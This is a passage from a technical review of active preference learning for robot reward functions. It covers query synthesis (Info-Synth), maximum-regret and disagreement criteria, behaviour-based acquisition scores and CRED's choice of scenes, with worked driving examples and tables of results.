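Info-Synth's model is the only one of these that penalises both extremes. However, f depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so a pair counts as too close only relative to its distance from the ideal point, and the model has no minimum difference that a person can notice. If the owner's favourite speed were 25.1 mph, the model would predict that she picks 25.1 over 24.9 mph 88% of the time. Bıyık and colleagues used this pair as an example of a question that no human could answer.

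### Deriving the ideal pair

Info-Synth searches for the pair p and q with the highest information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the person's own uncertainty about it. It assumes a Gaussian belief about z with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the belief spreads in each direction.

The first step puts the midpoint of the pair at μ. Each possible ideal point then has an equally likely counterpart on the other side of μ, with the opposite value of f. The two answers are therefore equally likely, so the robot's uncertainty about the answer reaches its maximum of one bit.

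The pair now has the form p = μ + ru and q = μ − ru, where u is a direction and r is half the separation. With S = z − μ for the unknown offset of the ideal point from the mean,

f = 4r u·S / (σ₀ √(2(‖S‖² + r²)² + 8r²(u·S)²)).

The second step chooses the direction u. The person's uncertainty is low when f is far from 0, so Nadagouda and colleagues maximise the average magnitude of f instead of minimising the expected entropy. For any given S and r, the magnitude of f grows with |u·S|, so they choose the direction in which S varies most under the belief, which is the principal eigenvector of Σ.

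The third step chooses r. If r is very small, the items are nearly identical, and if it is very large, both are far from anything the person would want. A rough calculation gives r = √Tr(Σ), where the trace Tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances. In this calculation, σ₀ only multiplies the average size of f by a constant, so it can't affect the best r, but Nadagouda and colleagues found that the best r varies with σ₀ in practice. They therefore search for the r that minimises the expected entropy, starting from the rough value. The search is over one number, however many features there are.

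### Does the derivation hold up?

The first step is not fully proved. Nadagouda and colleagues argue in an appendix that the mean μ must be the midpoint of p and q because the cut has to pass through μ. But the cut passes through μ whenever p and q are equally far from it. For example, in two dimensions with μ = (0, 0), the items (1, 5) and (−1, 5) are equally far from μ, but their midpoint is (0, 5).

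The conclusion still holds when u is an axis of the belief. Sliding the midpoint along the cut then keeps the answers equally likely, but on average it moves both items further from the ideal point without making their difference any clearer. So the person's uncertainty, not the robot's, determines the midpoint.

Handling the two terms one after the other is riskier. Optimizing only the person's uncertainty would favour useless questions, such as one item at μ and another very far away, which everyone would answer the same way. Info-Synth avoids these by fixing the midpoint first. The resulting pair is at best optimal among pairs centred on the mean, and there is no proof that an off-centre pair can't do slightly better.

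The argument for the direction also has a gap, because it treats ‖S‖ as fixed and then averages as if only u·S varied. An ideal point far out along the long axis is also far from μ overall, which makes f smaller. Comparing the belief's axes two at a time shows that the longest is still the best direction, under both the exact entropy and the substitute. The substitute therefore does little harm when choosing the direction, but it would do harm when choosing the separation, where Nadagouda and colleagues drop it. The main text has the correct version to implement, since the appendix prints a maximum in place of the minimum, which would make the program show two identical items.

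The response model worries me more than these gaps would suggest it should worry a mathematician.

In the rough formula, the separation depends on the width of the belief. With a mean of 25 mph and a standard deviation of 3 mph, Info-Synth would compare roughly 22 and 28 mph, which is a sensible query. With a standard deviation of 0.1 mph, it would compare about 24.9 and 25.1, and its user model would predict an equally reliable answer. People can't keep answering reliably as the difference shrinks, although simulated users who follow the model can. A smallest noticeable difference, like the δ in the "About Equal" model, would be a natural addition.

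### From the ideal pair to an available one

When the program has to choose from a dataset, replacing each ideal item with its nearest neighbour can change what the question tests, as with Vendrov and colleagues' hypothetical films. Suppose the ideal items are (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), and the nearest available ones are (0.05, 0.3) and (−0.05, −0.3). Each item has moved by about 0.3, but the direction of the difference between them has turned by about 80 degrees, so a question meant to test the first feature now mainly tests the second.

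Nadagouda and colleagues offer two remedies that both treat the pair as a unit. Each filters the available pairs with a score that is easy to compute, then computes the actual information gain of the remaining pairs and picks the best one.

Pair M-dist is meant for datasets with few dimensions. Near the ideal pair, the information gain falls off approximately as a quadratic function, so the loss from using another pair is about

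½ Δᵀ(−H)Δ,

where Δ is the change in all the coordinates of both items and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the information gain. This is a Mahalanobis distance, which counts a change heavily in directions where it costs a lot of information and lightly elsewhere. The approximation is good only close to the ideal pair, so it is least trustworthy when the dataset is sparse. H also has 2d rows and columns, or 256 of each for items with 128 features.

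Pair Opt-dist avoids H by scoring how far a pair departs from the three properties of the ideal one:

Σᵢ (bᵢ − μᵢ)² / Σᵢᵢ + λ ‖(p − q) − 2rv₁‖².

The first term penalises a midpoint b for its distance from the mean, with a smaller penalty in features where the belief is wide. The second term, in which v₁ is the principal eigenvector, penalises a difference with the wrong direction or length. The factor λ puts the two terms on the same scale and gives the second a tenth of the weight, because requiring the exact separation could leave too few pairs. Swapping p and q changes this score but not the question, so a program should try both orders.

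### Results on synthetic data and text summaries

Nadagouda and colleagues first simulated users with four-dimensional ideal points and asked each one 100 questions. With σ₀ = 0.001, Info-Synth and the constructed version of GaussSearch had very similar errors. With σ₀ = 0.1, Info-Synth was clearly better, and it also beat random constructed pairs. They acknowledge that GaussSearch is not an ideal baseline, since it wasn't designed for their response model. They averaged the results over only five simulated users.

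Info-Synth was also more accurate than scoring every pair in a set of 500 items. That set has 124,750 pairs, so constructing the question takes about 31,000 times less computation in four dimensions, ignoring constant factors. This is one of the few direct comparisons between constructing pairs and picking them. But the items were abstract points, and the program could show any point.

In a ten-dimensional test of ways to map the ideal pair to a dataset, Pair M-dist, exhaustive scoring and a method that tries combinations of several near neighbours did equally well with 500 items. With 100 items, the neighbour method stopped improving after a while, whereas Pair M-dist still matched exhaustive scoring and took less time. This fits the example above, since neighbours are further away in a sparse dataset.

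The second test used real people's recorded choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. A language model turned each summary into a vector, which Nadagouda and colleagues reduced to 128 numbers. For a user with 1,874 recorded comparisons, Pair Opt-dist predicted preferences about as accurately as exhaustive scoring and chose its questions much faster. Keeping 20% of the pairs after filtering was faster than keeping 60%, but required more questions to reach the same accuracy. Results were similar for two other users, with 1,010 and 837 comparisons. Nobody saw a constructed summary, so this experiment supports the filter but provides little evidence about synthesis. Exhaustive scoring was also feasible here because there were fewer than 2,000 candidates.

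### When no trajectory has the ideal features

For a robot, the formula may ask for features that no trajectory has.

Suppose a car starts 40 m behind another that drives at a steady 20 m/s, and can't overtake it during a five-second clip. The features are average speed and smallest distance between the cars, and the program is mainly uncertain about the owner's ideal speed. The ideal pair might be 24 m/s and 20 m/s, both with a gap of 40 m. The car can match the second by driving at a steady 20 m/s, but if it averages 24 m/s, it gains 20 m on the car ahead, so its smallest gap is at most 20 m. If the program uses a 24 m/s trajectory with a 20 m gap instead, the owner has to choose between a faster trajectory and one that keeps twice the distance, so her answer no longer depends only on her preference about speed.

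The ideal pair is easier to match when the reward is linear, because only the difference between the two trajectories' features matters. The program could compare driving at 20 m/s with driving at 16 m/s. The slower car only falls further behind, so the smallest gap in both clips is the 40 m at the start, and ψ is the same as for the ideal pair. The program still has to find two such trajectories, and they may not exist in a more crowded scene.

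One option is Pair Opt-dist, which simulates a bank of trajectories and chooses the pair closest to the ideal. The choice is then limited to trajectories in the bank. The alternative is Sadigh's search over controls, which does not use the formula for the ideal pair.

In their third experiment, Nadagouda and colleagues avoid the problem by searching a space in which the program can simulate every point. They tune three gains that set how strongly a wheeled robot's controller corrects errors along the path, across the path and in heading. Each question consists of two settings of the gains, which the simulator turns into two trajectories. The search uses the logarithms of the gains, so that doubling a small gain counts as much as doubling a large one.

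The answers came from a program that usually chose the setting with the smaller tracking error, meaning the largest gap between the actual and intended paths. It averaged the error over several paths, including a hairpin and a figure of eight, or over several starting states, such as 1 unit to the side or 45 degrees off course. Info-Synth had the lowest tracking error in every experiment. Picking from a sampled pool by information gain came second and sometimes did about as well. Random settings did worse.

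This is a harder test than the synthetic one because the answers depended on the trajectories, whereas the ideal-point model assumes they depend on distances between gains. It still falls short of learning what a person wants. An engineer who can compute the tracking error could minimise it without asking anyone. The approach also limits the questions to trajectories that some setting of the three gains can produce, and two very different settings may produce trajectories that look the same.

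## Building pairs from rival hypotheses about the reward

A program can avoid asking for features that no trajectory has by starting from the reward. It picks two weight vectors that are plausible under its belief, plans the best trajectory for each, and shows the person both. The robot can perform both plans because the planner works through the simulator. Each plan is also the best one for someone with those weights, so the person rarely has to choose between two motions that nobody would want.

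### Planning for two candidate rewards

Choosing two weight vectors is a smaller problem than choosing two control sequences. In Sadigh's search, choosing a pair of 20-step trajectories for a seven-joint arm means choosing 280 numbers. Two weight vectors for five features take ten, however long the trajectories are. The program has already sampled weight vectors from its belief distribution, so it can just score pairs of those samples.

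The drawback of building pairs this way is that it requires planning. Finding the best trajectory for one weight vector is itself a search over controls, and it can get stuck in a local optimum. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) ran this search from ten random starting points for every driving question. However, a robot needs a planner anyway to act on the reward it has learned. CRED, which also chooses the scene, plans for sampled rewards in the same way.

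If the reward weights are not sensible, the plan won't be either. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew their simulated users' weights from all directions and noted that some of these users want the car not to follow the road. Katz and colleagues ruled out such users by allowing only non-negative weights.

Planning also limits which pairs the program can build. Suppose the car starts a five-second clip 12 m behind another car, which drives at a steady 20 m/s. It can stay back, averaging 20 m/s with a smallest distance of 12 m, or overtake at an average of 24 m/s and pass within 2 m. Falling further back doesn't raise the smallest distance, and closing in without overtaking gives up a lot of distance for little extra speed, so only these two plans are ever best. The person prefers overtaking if tan t < 4/10, or t is below about 22 degrees.

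The only question available in this scene, then, is whether to overtake or stay back. A program that searches over controls can make other comparisons. It could compare a trajectory at 16 m/s with a 12 m gap to one at 21 m/s with a 7 m gap, which puts the threshold at 45 degrees, although neither trajectory is best for anyone.

### The disagreement criterion

Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, wanted to simulate air taxis landing before any flight data existed. Their program shows an expert two ways of landing and asks which looks more realistic. To build the question, it looks for the two samples from its belief that maximise

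p(w_A) p(w_B) + μ ‖w_A − w_B‖.

The first term favours weights that are likely given the answers so far, and the second favours weights that are far apart. The constant μ sets the balance between them. The program scores the pairs before it does any planning, so it plans only for the two sets of weights in the best-scoring pair.

Each option in a question was a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. The expert saw several landings by each policy from the same starting states. Computing a policy required finding the value of 16 actions in each of 48,000 states. Katz and colleagues kept a large reward for landing fixed, so that every policy ended on the ground, and learned the weights for acceleration, jerk and speed near the ground. Generating a question took under 15 seconds on one processor.

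In simulation, small values of μ worked badly, probably because the two samples were too close together to make an informative question. Performance improved up to about μ = 500. But the right value depends on how narrow the belief already is. If the belief shrinks to a tenth of its width in two directions, its density rises a hundredfold and the product of two densities ten-thousandfold, while the distances fall to a tenth. A value of μ that suits the first question may therefore be wrong for the twentieth. The driving paper has the opposite problem, because it uses the belief before rescaling, and those unscaled values get smaller with every answer.

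The air taxi paper compares disagreement only with probabilistic Q-Eval, which looks for two samples whose perpendicular bisector splits the belief evenly. It does not test volume removal or information gain. Disagreement and Q-Eval both came close to the true weights after about 40 questions, and disagreement did so faster. One possible reason is that the person's answer does not split the belief at the bisector. In the overtaking scene, the bisector between candidates at 0 and 90 degrees is at 45 degrees, but the person's answer separates angles below 22 degrees from those above.

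This is weak evidence, since the answers came from a single hidden reward function. Random errors in 10% of the answers did little harm and errors in 20% slowed learning, but with errors in 30% the estimate no longer approached the true weights. In the driving paper, 15 people each answered 100 disagreement questions, but the study tested whether a neural network could learn a missing feature, not whether the questions were good.

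### Maximum regret

Disagreement measures how far apart the weights are, but distant weights can lead to the same plan. In the overtaking scene, a person at 25 degrees and a person at 85 degrees both want the car to stay back, so learning which of them is in the car would not change how it drives there.

Regret measures what a mistake costs. It is the reward that a person with weights w loses when the robot follows the plan made for the wrong weights ŵ:

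regret(ŵ, w) = w·φ(plan for w) − w·φ(plan for ŵ)

This difference is zero if the two plans are the same and can't be negative, because no trajectory is better for her than her own best plan. Wilde and colleagues (2020) used a ratio instead. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses the difference, which is easier to work with when rewards can be negative.

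The maximum regret criterion picks the two weight vectors that maximise

P(w_A) P(w_B) [regret(w_A, w_B) + regret(w_B, w_A)].

Both hypotheses must be likely, and mistaking either for the other must be expensive. Writing out the two regrets gives a simple expression for the part in square brackets:

(w_A − w_B)·ψ,

where ψ is the feature difference between the two plans. The criterion therefore combines the distance between the weights with the difference in behaviour that it produces. In the overtaking scene, ψ is (4, −10) when the plans differ and zero when they don't.

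| Candidate angles | Distance between weights | Best plans | Sum of regrets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25° and 85° | 1.00 | both stay back | 0 |
| 15° and 25° | 0.17 | overtake, stay back | 1.9 |
| 0° and 90° | 1.41 | overtake, stay back | 14 |

If all candidates are equally likely, disagreement ranks the first pair above the second, even though the first pair would show the same trajectory twice. Both criteria would choose the third pair. With one unknown angle, the two most distant candidates always have different plans if any two candidates do, but with more features they may share a plan even when other candidates' plans differ.

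The sum of regrets also equals the reward difference between the plans for a person with weights w_A plus the difference for a person with weights w_B. Maximizing it therefore tends to produce easy questions, even though it doesn't measure the person's uncertainty. Under the logistic model, someone at 0 degrees would pick overtaking 98% of the time, and someone at 90 degrees would almost never pick it. But the real person's weights may match neither. If she is at 25 degrees, she picks staying back, her better option, only 65% of the time.

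Finding the best pair exactly is hard. Wilde (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning*, reduces subset sum, a standard hard problem, to a version of this problem for discrete planners. In practice, the program samples a few hundred weight vectors, plans a trajectory for each in advance and scores every pair. The method therefore still chooses from a sampled pool, but each trajectory in the pool is optimal for one of the sampled weight vectors. The plans can be reused throughout the session as long as the scene stays the same.

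### Comparisons with information gain

Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain over ten questions in three simulated tasks, with 200 runs of each driving task. They scored the weights by a rescaled version of the alignment score, and the behaviour by how much worse the learned path was than the best one for the simulated user.

The tasks were the usual driving scene with four features, a harder version with more features, and a mobile robot crossing a space with 18 areas that a user had marked as desirable or undesirable. A year later, the slider paper compared the two criteria again, using 20 questions in a driving scene with ten features. Its simulated users either chose among A, B and "About Equal" or moved a slider to show how strongly they preferred one trajectory. The last two rows of the table come from that paper.

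| Task | Questions | Score on weights | Score on behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving, 4 features | 10 | information gain better | about equal |
| Driving, more features | 10 | little progress by either | regret better |
| Mobile robot, 19 features | 10 | equally poor | regret much better |
| Driving, 10 features, three answers | 20 | 0.77 for information gain, 0.67 for regret | 0.97 for both |
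| Driving, 10 features, slider | 20 | 0.86 for information gain, 0.76 for regret | 1.00 for both |

Which method does better depends on the measure, since information gain is never worse than regret on weights and regret is never clearly worse on behaviour. In the slider test, alignments of 0.86 and 0.76 correspond to errors of roughly 31 and 41 degrees, yet both methods collected essentially all the available reward. The robot only had to choose among 200 trajectories, which probably made it easier to earn high reward despite errors in the weights.

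The gap is largest in the mobile robot task. The regret method found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions. With information gain, the median error reached zero after eight questions, but the average was still about 0.15 because some runs had large errors. The robot had between 5 and 32 distinct paths to choose from. Even with 32 equally likely paths, five questions are enough to find the best one if each rules out half of those remaining. The weights have 19 dimensions, so a method that tries to identify the best path has a much easier task than one that tries to learn the weights.

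Regret also led to easier questions. In the four-feature driving task, the simulated user had a 94% chance of giving the right answer with regret, compared with 84% with information gain. The gap was smaller in the harder driving task (96% and 92%), and with the mobile robot the chance was 99% for both methods.

In the driving tasks, questions for the information gain method came from 500,000 pairs of random trajectories, while questions for the regret method came from the optimal plans for 200 sampled weight vectors. Wilde and colleagues report that using the optimal plans for information gain as well made no difference in these tasks. In the mobile robot task, random paths worked so poorly for information gain that the researchers used the same plans for both methods. So better trajectories don't explain the results. However, regret's advantage in the harder driving task did not reappear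 in the slider paper's ten-feature version, and neither paper tested regret questions on real people.

### Is learning every weight wasteful?

These results support a more general objection to volume removal and information gain. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that identifying all the weights is the wrong goal. Their argument runs roughly like this:

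1. People want the robot to behave well, and the weights matter only because they affect its behaviour.
2. Many different weights produce the same behaviour.
3. Information gain rewards a question for separating weights, whether or not they produce different behaviour.
4. People will answer only a limited number of questions.
5. So information gain will spend some of those questions on distinctions that don't matter.

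The second premise, the empirical one, holds up well in the tasks researchers have examined. An earlier method, *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019), divides the weights into regions that share one optimal path and tries to rule out whole regions. Such regions must exist with a discrete planner, since there are finitely many paths and infinitely many weights. Wilde and colleagues found something similar in the continuous driving task. Across 3,000 random weight vectors, the errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters.

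In the overtaking scene, suppose every angle from 0 to 90 degrees is equally likely and the person never errs. The question with its threshold at 45 degrees then yields 1 bit of information and the one at 22 degrees yields 0.80, so maximizing information gain selects the first. But only the second is certain to settle what the car should do, because learning that the angle is below 45 degrees leaves both plans possible.

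This shows that choosing questions by information gain can waste some of them, but not that it usually wastes many. The ties in the table suggest that a question that splits the weights well will often split the plans well too.

### Scoring a question by the behaviour it settles

Ellis and colleagues accept the reasoning behind maximum regret but object that it needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any reward. Their alternative asks the designer for a function f(w, w′) that says how similarly two reward functions behave. The program then picks the pair of trajectories with the highest value of

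Σ E[P(answer | w) P(answer | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(answer | w)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers and w and w′ are independent draws from the current belief. This is the similarity that two random draws from the belief would have, on average, after the person has answered. One draw stands in for the true reward, which the program doesn't know. Bayes' rule has already turned the updated belief into the current one, so the program needs to sample only once per question.

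As an example, let f be 1 if two weight vectors lead to the same plan and 0 otherwise. In the overtaking scene, two randomly drawn weight vectors lead to the same plan 63% of the time before any question is asked. This rises to 75% on average after the question at 45 degrees, and to 100% after the one at 22 degrees. The 22-degree question therefore scores higher, even though its information gain is lower.

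That choice of f makes the planner necessary again, because the program has to compute each plan before comparing them. The three versions in the paper avoid this. One measures how well each reward function predicts choices made according to the other. Another compares the choice probabilities that two reward functions assign to a given set of trajectories. The last uses EPIC, a distance from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that compares reward functions without training a policy for either. A small EPIC distance to the true reward predicts low regret.

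Ellis and colleagues tested their score against information gain in three simulations where the program learned in one domain and had to perform in another:

- In a synthetic task with 15 features, the two domains had different distributions of features.
- In a feeding task, the questions showed one model of robot arm and the learned reward had to work on another. The unknown was where the patient wanted the spoon.
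- In a text task, the program learned what counts as good writing from comments on a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum. The comments were real, but the preferences came from 50 randomly generated reward functions.

Their versions beat information gain in all three tasks, by up to 85%. The margin is hard to interpret because the new score differed in two ways. It was based on behaviour, and through f it could also use information about the domain where the robot would end up, which information gain did not have. They also measured success only by the kinds of similarity that their versions optimise, so the results don't show which method learned the weights better. They did not run maximum regret, even in the feeding task, where planning a reach to a given point looks feasible.

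### Weights that agree on one road and differ on another

One reply to this argument is that whether two people want the same behaviour depends on the scene. If the road had an extra lane, the car could overtake with 6 m to spare instead of 2, and the threshold between the two plans would move from 22 to 34 degrees. The person at 25 degrees would then want to overtake, while the one at 85 degrees would still want to stay back. A program that did not distinguish between them on the narrow road might now drive the second person past the other car, reducing her reward by 5.6 units.

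Each new scene can distinguish weight vectors that produced the same behavior in earlier scenes. If the robot could meet every possible feature difference, two weight vectors would produce the same behavior everywhere only if they pointed in the same direction, and learning the direction of w would be the right goal after all. Ellis and colleagues address this by computing their scores on trajectories from the environment where the robot will work, which helps if the designer knows which environment that is.

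Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) give a small example of the same problem in *Do we use the Right Measure?*. A user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one. One estimate gives these features weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both have an alignment of 0.98. For one goal location, the first estimate loses 0.08 units of reward and the second loses 0.52. For another, the first loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing. Which estimate has the better behaviour score therefore depends on the goal location, even though their alignment is the same.

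It is less clear how often this matters. In 2020, Wilde and colleagues took random estimates of the weights for the driving task and moved the other car to create five new scenes. The path error in the original scene had a correlation of 0.92 with the error in the new scenes, compared with 0.28 for the weight error. The driving result seems to strongly support scoring behaviour, but with the mobile robot neither error was predictive, because knowing how much a user minds one area doesn't help predict how much they mind the others.

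Wilde and Alonso-Mora later found a much weaker link. They correlated relative reward in one scene with relative reward in another, separately for each user and pair of scenes. In the driving task, the correlations averaged 0.48 and ranged from −0.57 to 0.90. The two papers sampled weights and computed correlations differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the later results give much less reason to trust a good result in a single scene. Alignment predicted behaviour no better, with average correlations between 0.41 and 0.45 in three tasks.

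They also prove that an alignment of anything less than 1 puts no limit on how much reward the robot can lose. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the result relies on unlimited feature differences. If the true and estimated weights have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, the loss is at most

‖ψ‖ sin θ,

where ψ is the feature difference between the two plans. An alignment of 0.98 therefore limits the loss to a fifth of the largest feature difference the robot can produce. That's a loose limit, but it holds in every scene, including those that nobody thought of during training. No score for behaviour in one scene offers that, and it is the best reason to keep learning weights for a robot that will face many different situations.

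In work on more general reward learning, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) show in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can look fine when researchers judge it by the policy trained alongside it, but fail to train a new policy from scratch. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes scoring a reward function by whether it ranks distributions of trajectories as a person does, which tests more than a single best plan.

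Measures that work with real people, such as how well the learned belief predicts held-out answers and what people think of the result, can also disagree. In the slider paper's user studies, with 18 and 14 participants, the belief learned from slider answers predicted held-out answers significantly better than the belief learned from answers with an "About Equal" option. But when participants rated the trajectory that the robot had learned, the difference was not significant.

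## Choosing the situation as well as the trajectories

The empty road example showed that the scene limits what a person's answer can reveal. A program that chooses the scene along with the trajectories can add another car and place it where it will make her answer most informative.

### The empty road

If the length of w is not fixed, answers on an empty road reveal nothing at all about the distance weight w₂. They depend only on the speed weight w₁, because ψ = (a, 0) and

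P(she picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a w₁)).

Suppose one person has weights (0.5, 0.1) and another has (0.5, 0.8). If A is 4 m/s faster, both pick it 88% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of both sets of weights by the same number after every answer, so no number of such questions can tell them apart.

If the program fixes the length of w at 1, as in the examples with a single angle t, the answers do shift its belief about distance. A person with t at 15 degrees would pick the faster trajectory 98% of the time, and a person with t at 75 degrees only 74% of the time. So if she sometimes picks the slower trajectory, the program raises its estimate of how much she values distance, even though she may just have been inattentive.

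This can happen even when the road isn't empty. Sadigh measures closeness to the other car with a bell-shaped function of the distance between them. The function is practically zero unless the cars are near each other, so a car 200 m ahead has almost the same effect as no car.

Adding a nearby car makes it possible to ask about distance, and the details of the scene determine which questions can be asked. In the overtaking scene, the person chooses between staying 12 m behind the other car at 20 m/s and overtaking it at an average of 24 m/s. Their choice depends on how much room the road leaves for passing.

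| Smallest distance when overtaking | ψ (overtaking minus staying back) | She overtakes if t is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m | (4, −10) | 22° |
| 6 m | (4, −6) | 34° |
| 8 m | (4, −4) | 45° |
| 10 m | (4, −2) | 63° |
| no other car | (4, 0) | 90° |

A program that shows only planned trajectories can ask just one question per scene here, so it has to change the scene to move the threshold. If she never errs and prefers to stay back when the clearance is 8 m, the next threshold should be at 67.5 degrees, which requires a clearance of 10.3 m.

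### One search for everything

Sadigh's volume removal method already chooses the scene, since its gradient search can adjust the starting state and the other agents' actions along with the two trajectories.

One of her baselines comes close to testing the effect of scene choice. It picked a scene at random, sampled two weight vectors from the current belief, and planned the best trajectory for each. The full method reached a significantly higher alignment score, but it chose both the scene and the trajectories by volume removal, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of scene contributed.

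A gradient search also needs the scene to be described by numbers that can change smoothly, such as the coordinates of a starting position. It can't be used to choose between a grass and a gravel street surface.

### CRED

CRED stands for "counterfactual reasoning and environment design". Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, introduced it for delivery robots, and Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, extended it to other tasks and tested it with people. It looks for the scene and pair of trajectories with the highest information gain,

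max over θ of [ max over (A, B) of gain(A, B; θ) ],

where θ is a list of environment parameters, such as the surface of each street or the positions of the objects on a table. The inner maximum covers only the trajectories that are possible in scene θ.

For the inner step, the program samples weight vectors from its belief with the adaptive Metropolis algorithm. It keeps a smaller set of vectors that point in very different directions, since similar weights often lead to the same plan. It then plans the best trajectory for each of these vectors in scene θ, computes the information gain of every pair of plans and returns the pair with the highest gain. The plans are counterfactual because each one is what the robot would do if that weight vector were the true one.

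The outer step searches over scenes by Bayesian optimisation, a method for functions that are expensive to evaluate and have no usable gradient. The program fits a Gaussian process to the scenes it has tried so far. For any untried scene, this gives a predicted gain μ(θ) and an uncertainty σ(θ). The program next tries the scene with the highest value of

μ(θ) + κσ(θ),

where κ sets how much it favours scenes it knows little about. Suppose one scene has a predicted gain of 0.5 bits with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.4 bits with an uncertainty of 0.2. With κ = 1, the scores are 0.55 and 0.60, so the program tries the second. It runs the inner step there, adds the result to the Gaussian process and repeats. After a fixed number of rounds, it shows the person the best pair it has found, in the scene where it found it.

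The inner step considers only optimal plans, so in the overtaking scene with 2 m to spare it would miss the question whose threshold is at 45 degrees. The outer search can compensate by finding the scene with 8 m to spare.

### Results in unseen scenes

In 2025, Tung and colleagues tested CRED on two simulated navigation tasks, with ten simulated users whose weights they chose to be as varied as possible. The first task, GridWorld, is a 15 × 15 grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass. GPT-4 produced four grids, one for training and three for testing. The second task used street data from OpenStreetMap. The program learned on a small artificial network of 9 junctions and 12 streets, then chose routes on a real map, where distances, travel times and climbs covered much wider ranges.

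Each grid had 225 cells, too many for Bayesian optimisation to search over their surfaces directly. Tung and colleagues therefore used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each grid into a short list of numbers, and searched over those numbers. For the street network, searching directly over the 36 distances, times and climbs worked better.

The main baseline picked the pair with the highest information gain from a pool of random trajectories. Another baseline followed the best policy for the average weights under the belief, with 25% random actions. Two other versions each used half of CRED. The table shows how much reward the learned weights lost in the test scenes, as a percentage of the reward from the best policy.

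| Method | Scene for the questions | GridWorld | OpenStreetMap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random trajectories | fixed | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Policy for average weights | fixed | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| Policy for average weights | chosen | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Plans for sampled weights | fixed | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| CRED | chosen | 0.70% | 0.01% |

Neither half of CRED beat random trajectories on its own, and on the street maps both did worse. This makes sense, because a comparison reveals little unless the two trajectories are planned for different weights and the scene makes those plans differ. With both halves, CRED converged within 15 questions, while the pool of random trajectories needed about 25 and sometimes did not converge.

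The GridWorld result is the stronger of the two. CRED's advantage over every other method there was statistically significant. On the street maps, Tung and colleagues report a 97% reduction compared with the best baseline, but that baseline lost only a third of a percent of the reward, and they do not mark the difference as significant.

In both tasks, the baselines with a fixed scene had to generalise from one environment, while CRED's queries could cover many. The 2025 results therefore show that varied scenes help when the pairs are good. Random scenes might have worked just as well, so it is still unclear whether the program has to choose them carefully.

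### Chosen scenes against random ones

Tung and colleagues add that comparison in their 2026 paper, using three tasks: landing a spacecraft in winds of different strengths, carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and delivering food over streets with different surfaces. This time they measured the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values, which tests the reward function but not the robot's behaviour in new scenes.

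CRED reached correlations of 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for the streets. It passed 0.95 within 4 questions for the lander and 10 for the table. With the policy for the average weights, the correlation levelled off at around 0.6, and the questions stopped being informative after about 8 of them. Removing either half of CRED lowered the final correlation or slowed learning in every task.

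Tung and colleagues then replaced the search for scenes with domain randomisation, which draws them uniformly at random. They allowed as many random scenes as the Bayesian optimisation would have tried. CRED beat all the randomised versions except one, which showed random trajectories in random scenes and did about as well as CRED on the street task. Those trajectories did not have to reach the destination, so their features varied more.

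Twenty-five people then answered six questions per task with each of three methods: CRED, this randomised method and the policy for the average weights. On the street task, the median correlations were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. On the table task, they were 0.97, 0.75 and 0.51, although CRED's lead over the randomised method there was not statistically significant. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer and less mentally demanding. Random trajectories that don't reach the goal may confuse real users, even if a simulated user's answers about them are informative.

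This is good evidence for CRED as a whole, but weaker evidence for its choice of scenes, because the study did not test planned trajectories in random scenes, which would have isolated the effect of that choice. Participants were also following instructions, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, and the result was scored against weights the researchers had set. If a participant minded asphalt a little less than those weights implied, the program would have looked less accurate.

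### Designing scenes for demonstrations

The same problem arises when a robot learns from demonstrations. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), which CRED builds on, gives the example of a maze with three goal squares and some lava. An expert who wants to finish quickly always walks to the nearest goal. A thousand demonstrations in that maze would not reveal the other two goals, but blocking the way to the nearest one might.

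Their program chooses the scene where its current knowledge would serve the person worst. In the notation used for comparisons, it looks for

max over scenes of min over plans of E[ w·φ(best plan for w) − w·φ(plan) ],

where the average runs over the belief about w. This is the regret that remains when the robot picks the best single plan it can, given what it knows. For example, suppose the car owner's angle is either 15 or 75 degrees, with equal probability. The remaining regret is 0.64 when overtaking leaves 2 m to spare, 1.41 with 8 m and 0.45 with 10 m. On an empty road it is 0, because both possible owners want to drive fast.

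The regret is also close to 0 in a scene where no policy can do well, so the program avoids mazes with no way through. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the regret reaches 0 in every scene in the set, optimising the average reward under the belief leads to optimal behaviour in all of them.

In the maze experiment, the program received two demonstrations in each of three mazes. It located all three goals and the strips of lava with chosen mazes, but missed at least one goal with a single fixed maze or three random ones. Some of the random mazes had no solution, so they gave it no information.

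The larger experiments are a better test of generalisation. Kleine Buening and colleagues built 20 scenes for demonstrations and 10 separate ones for testing, by adding walls to a maze or changing gravity and the robot's body. Each method learned a reward from 50 demonstrations. The researchers trained a new policy on that reward in every test scene and scored it from 0 (random behaviour) to 100 (the expert).

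| Task | Chosen scenes | Random scenes | One scene |
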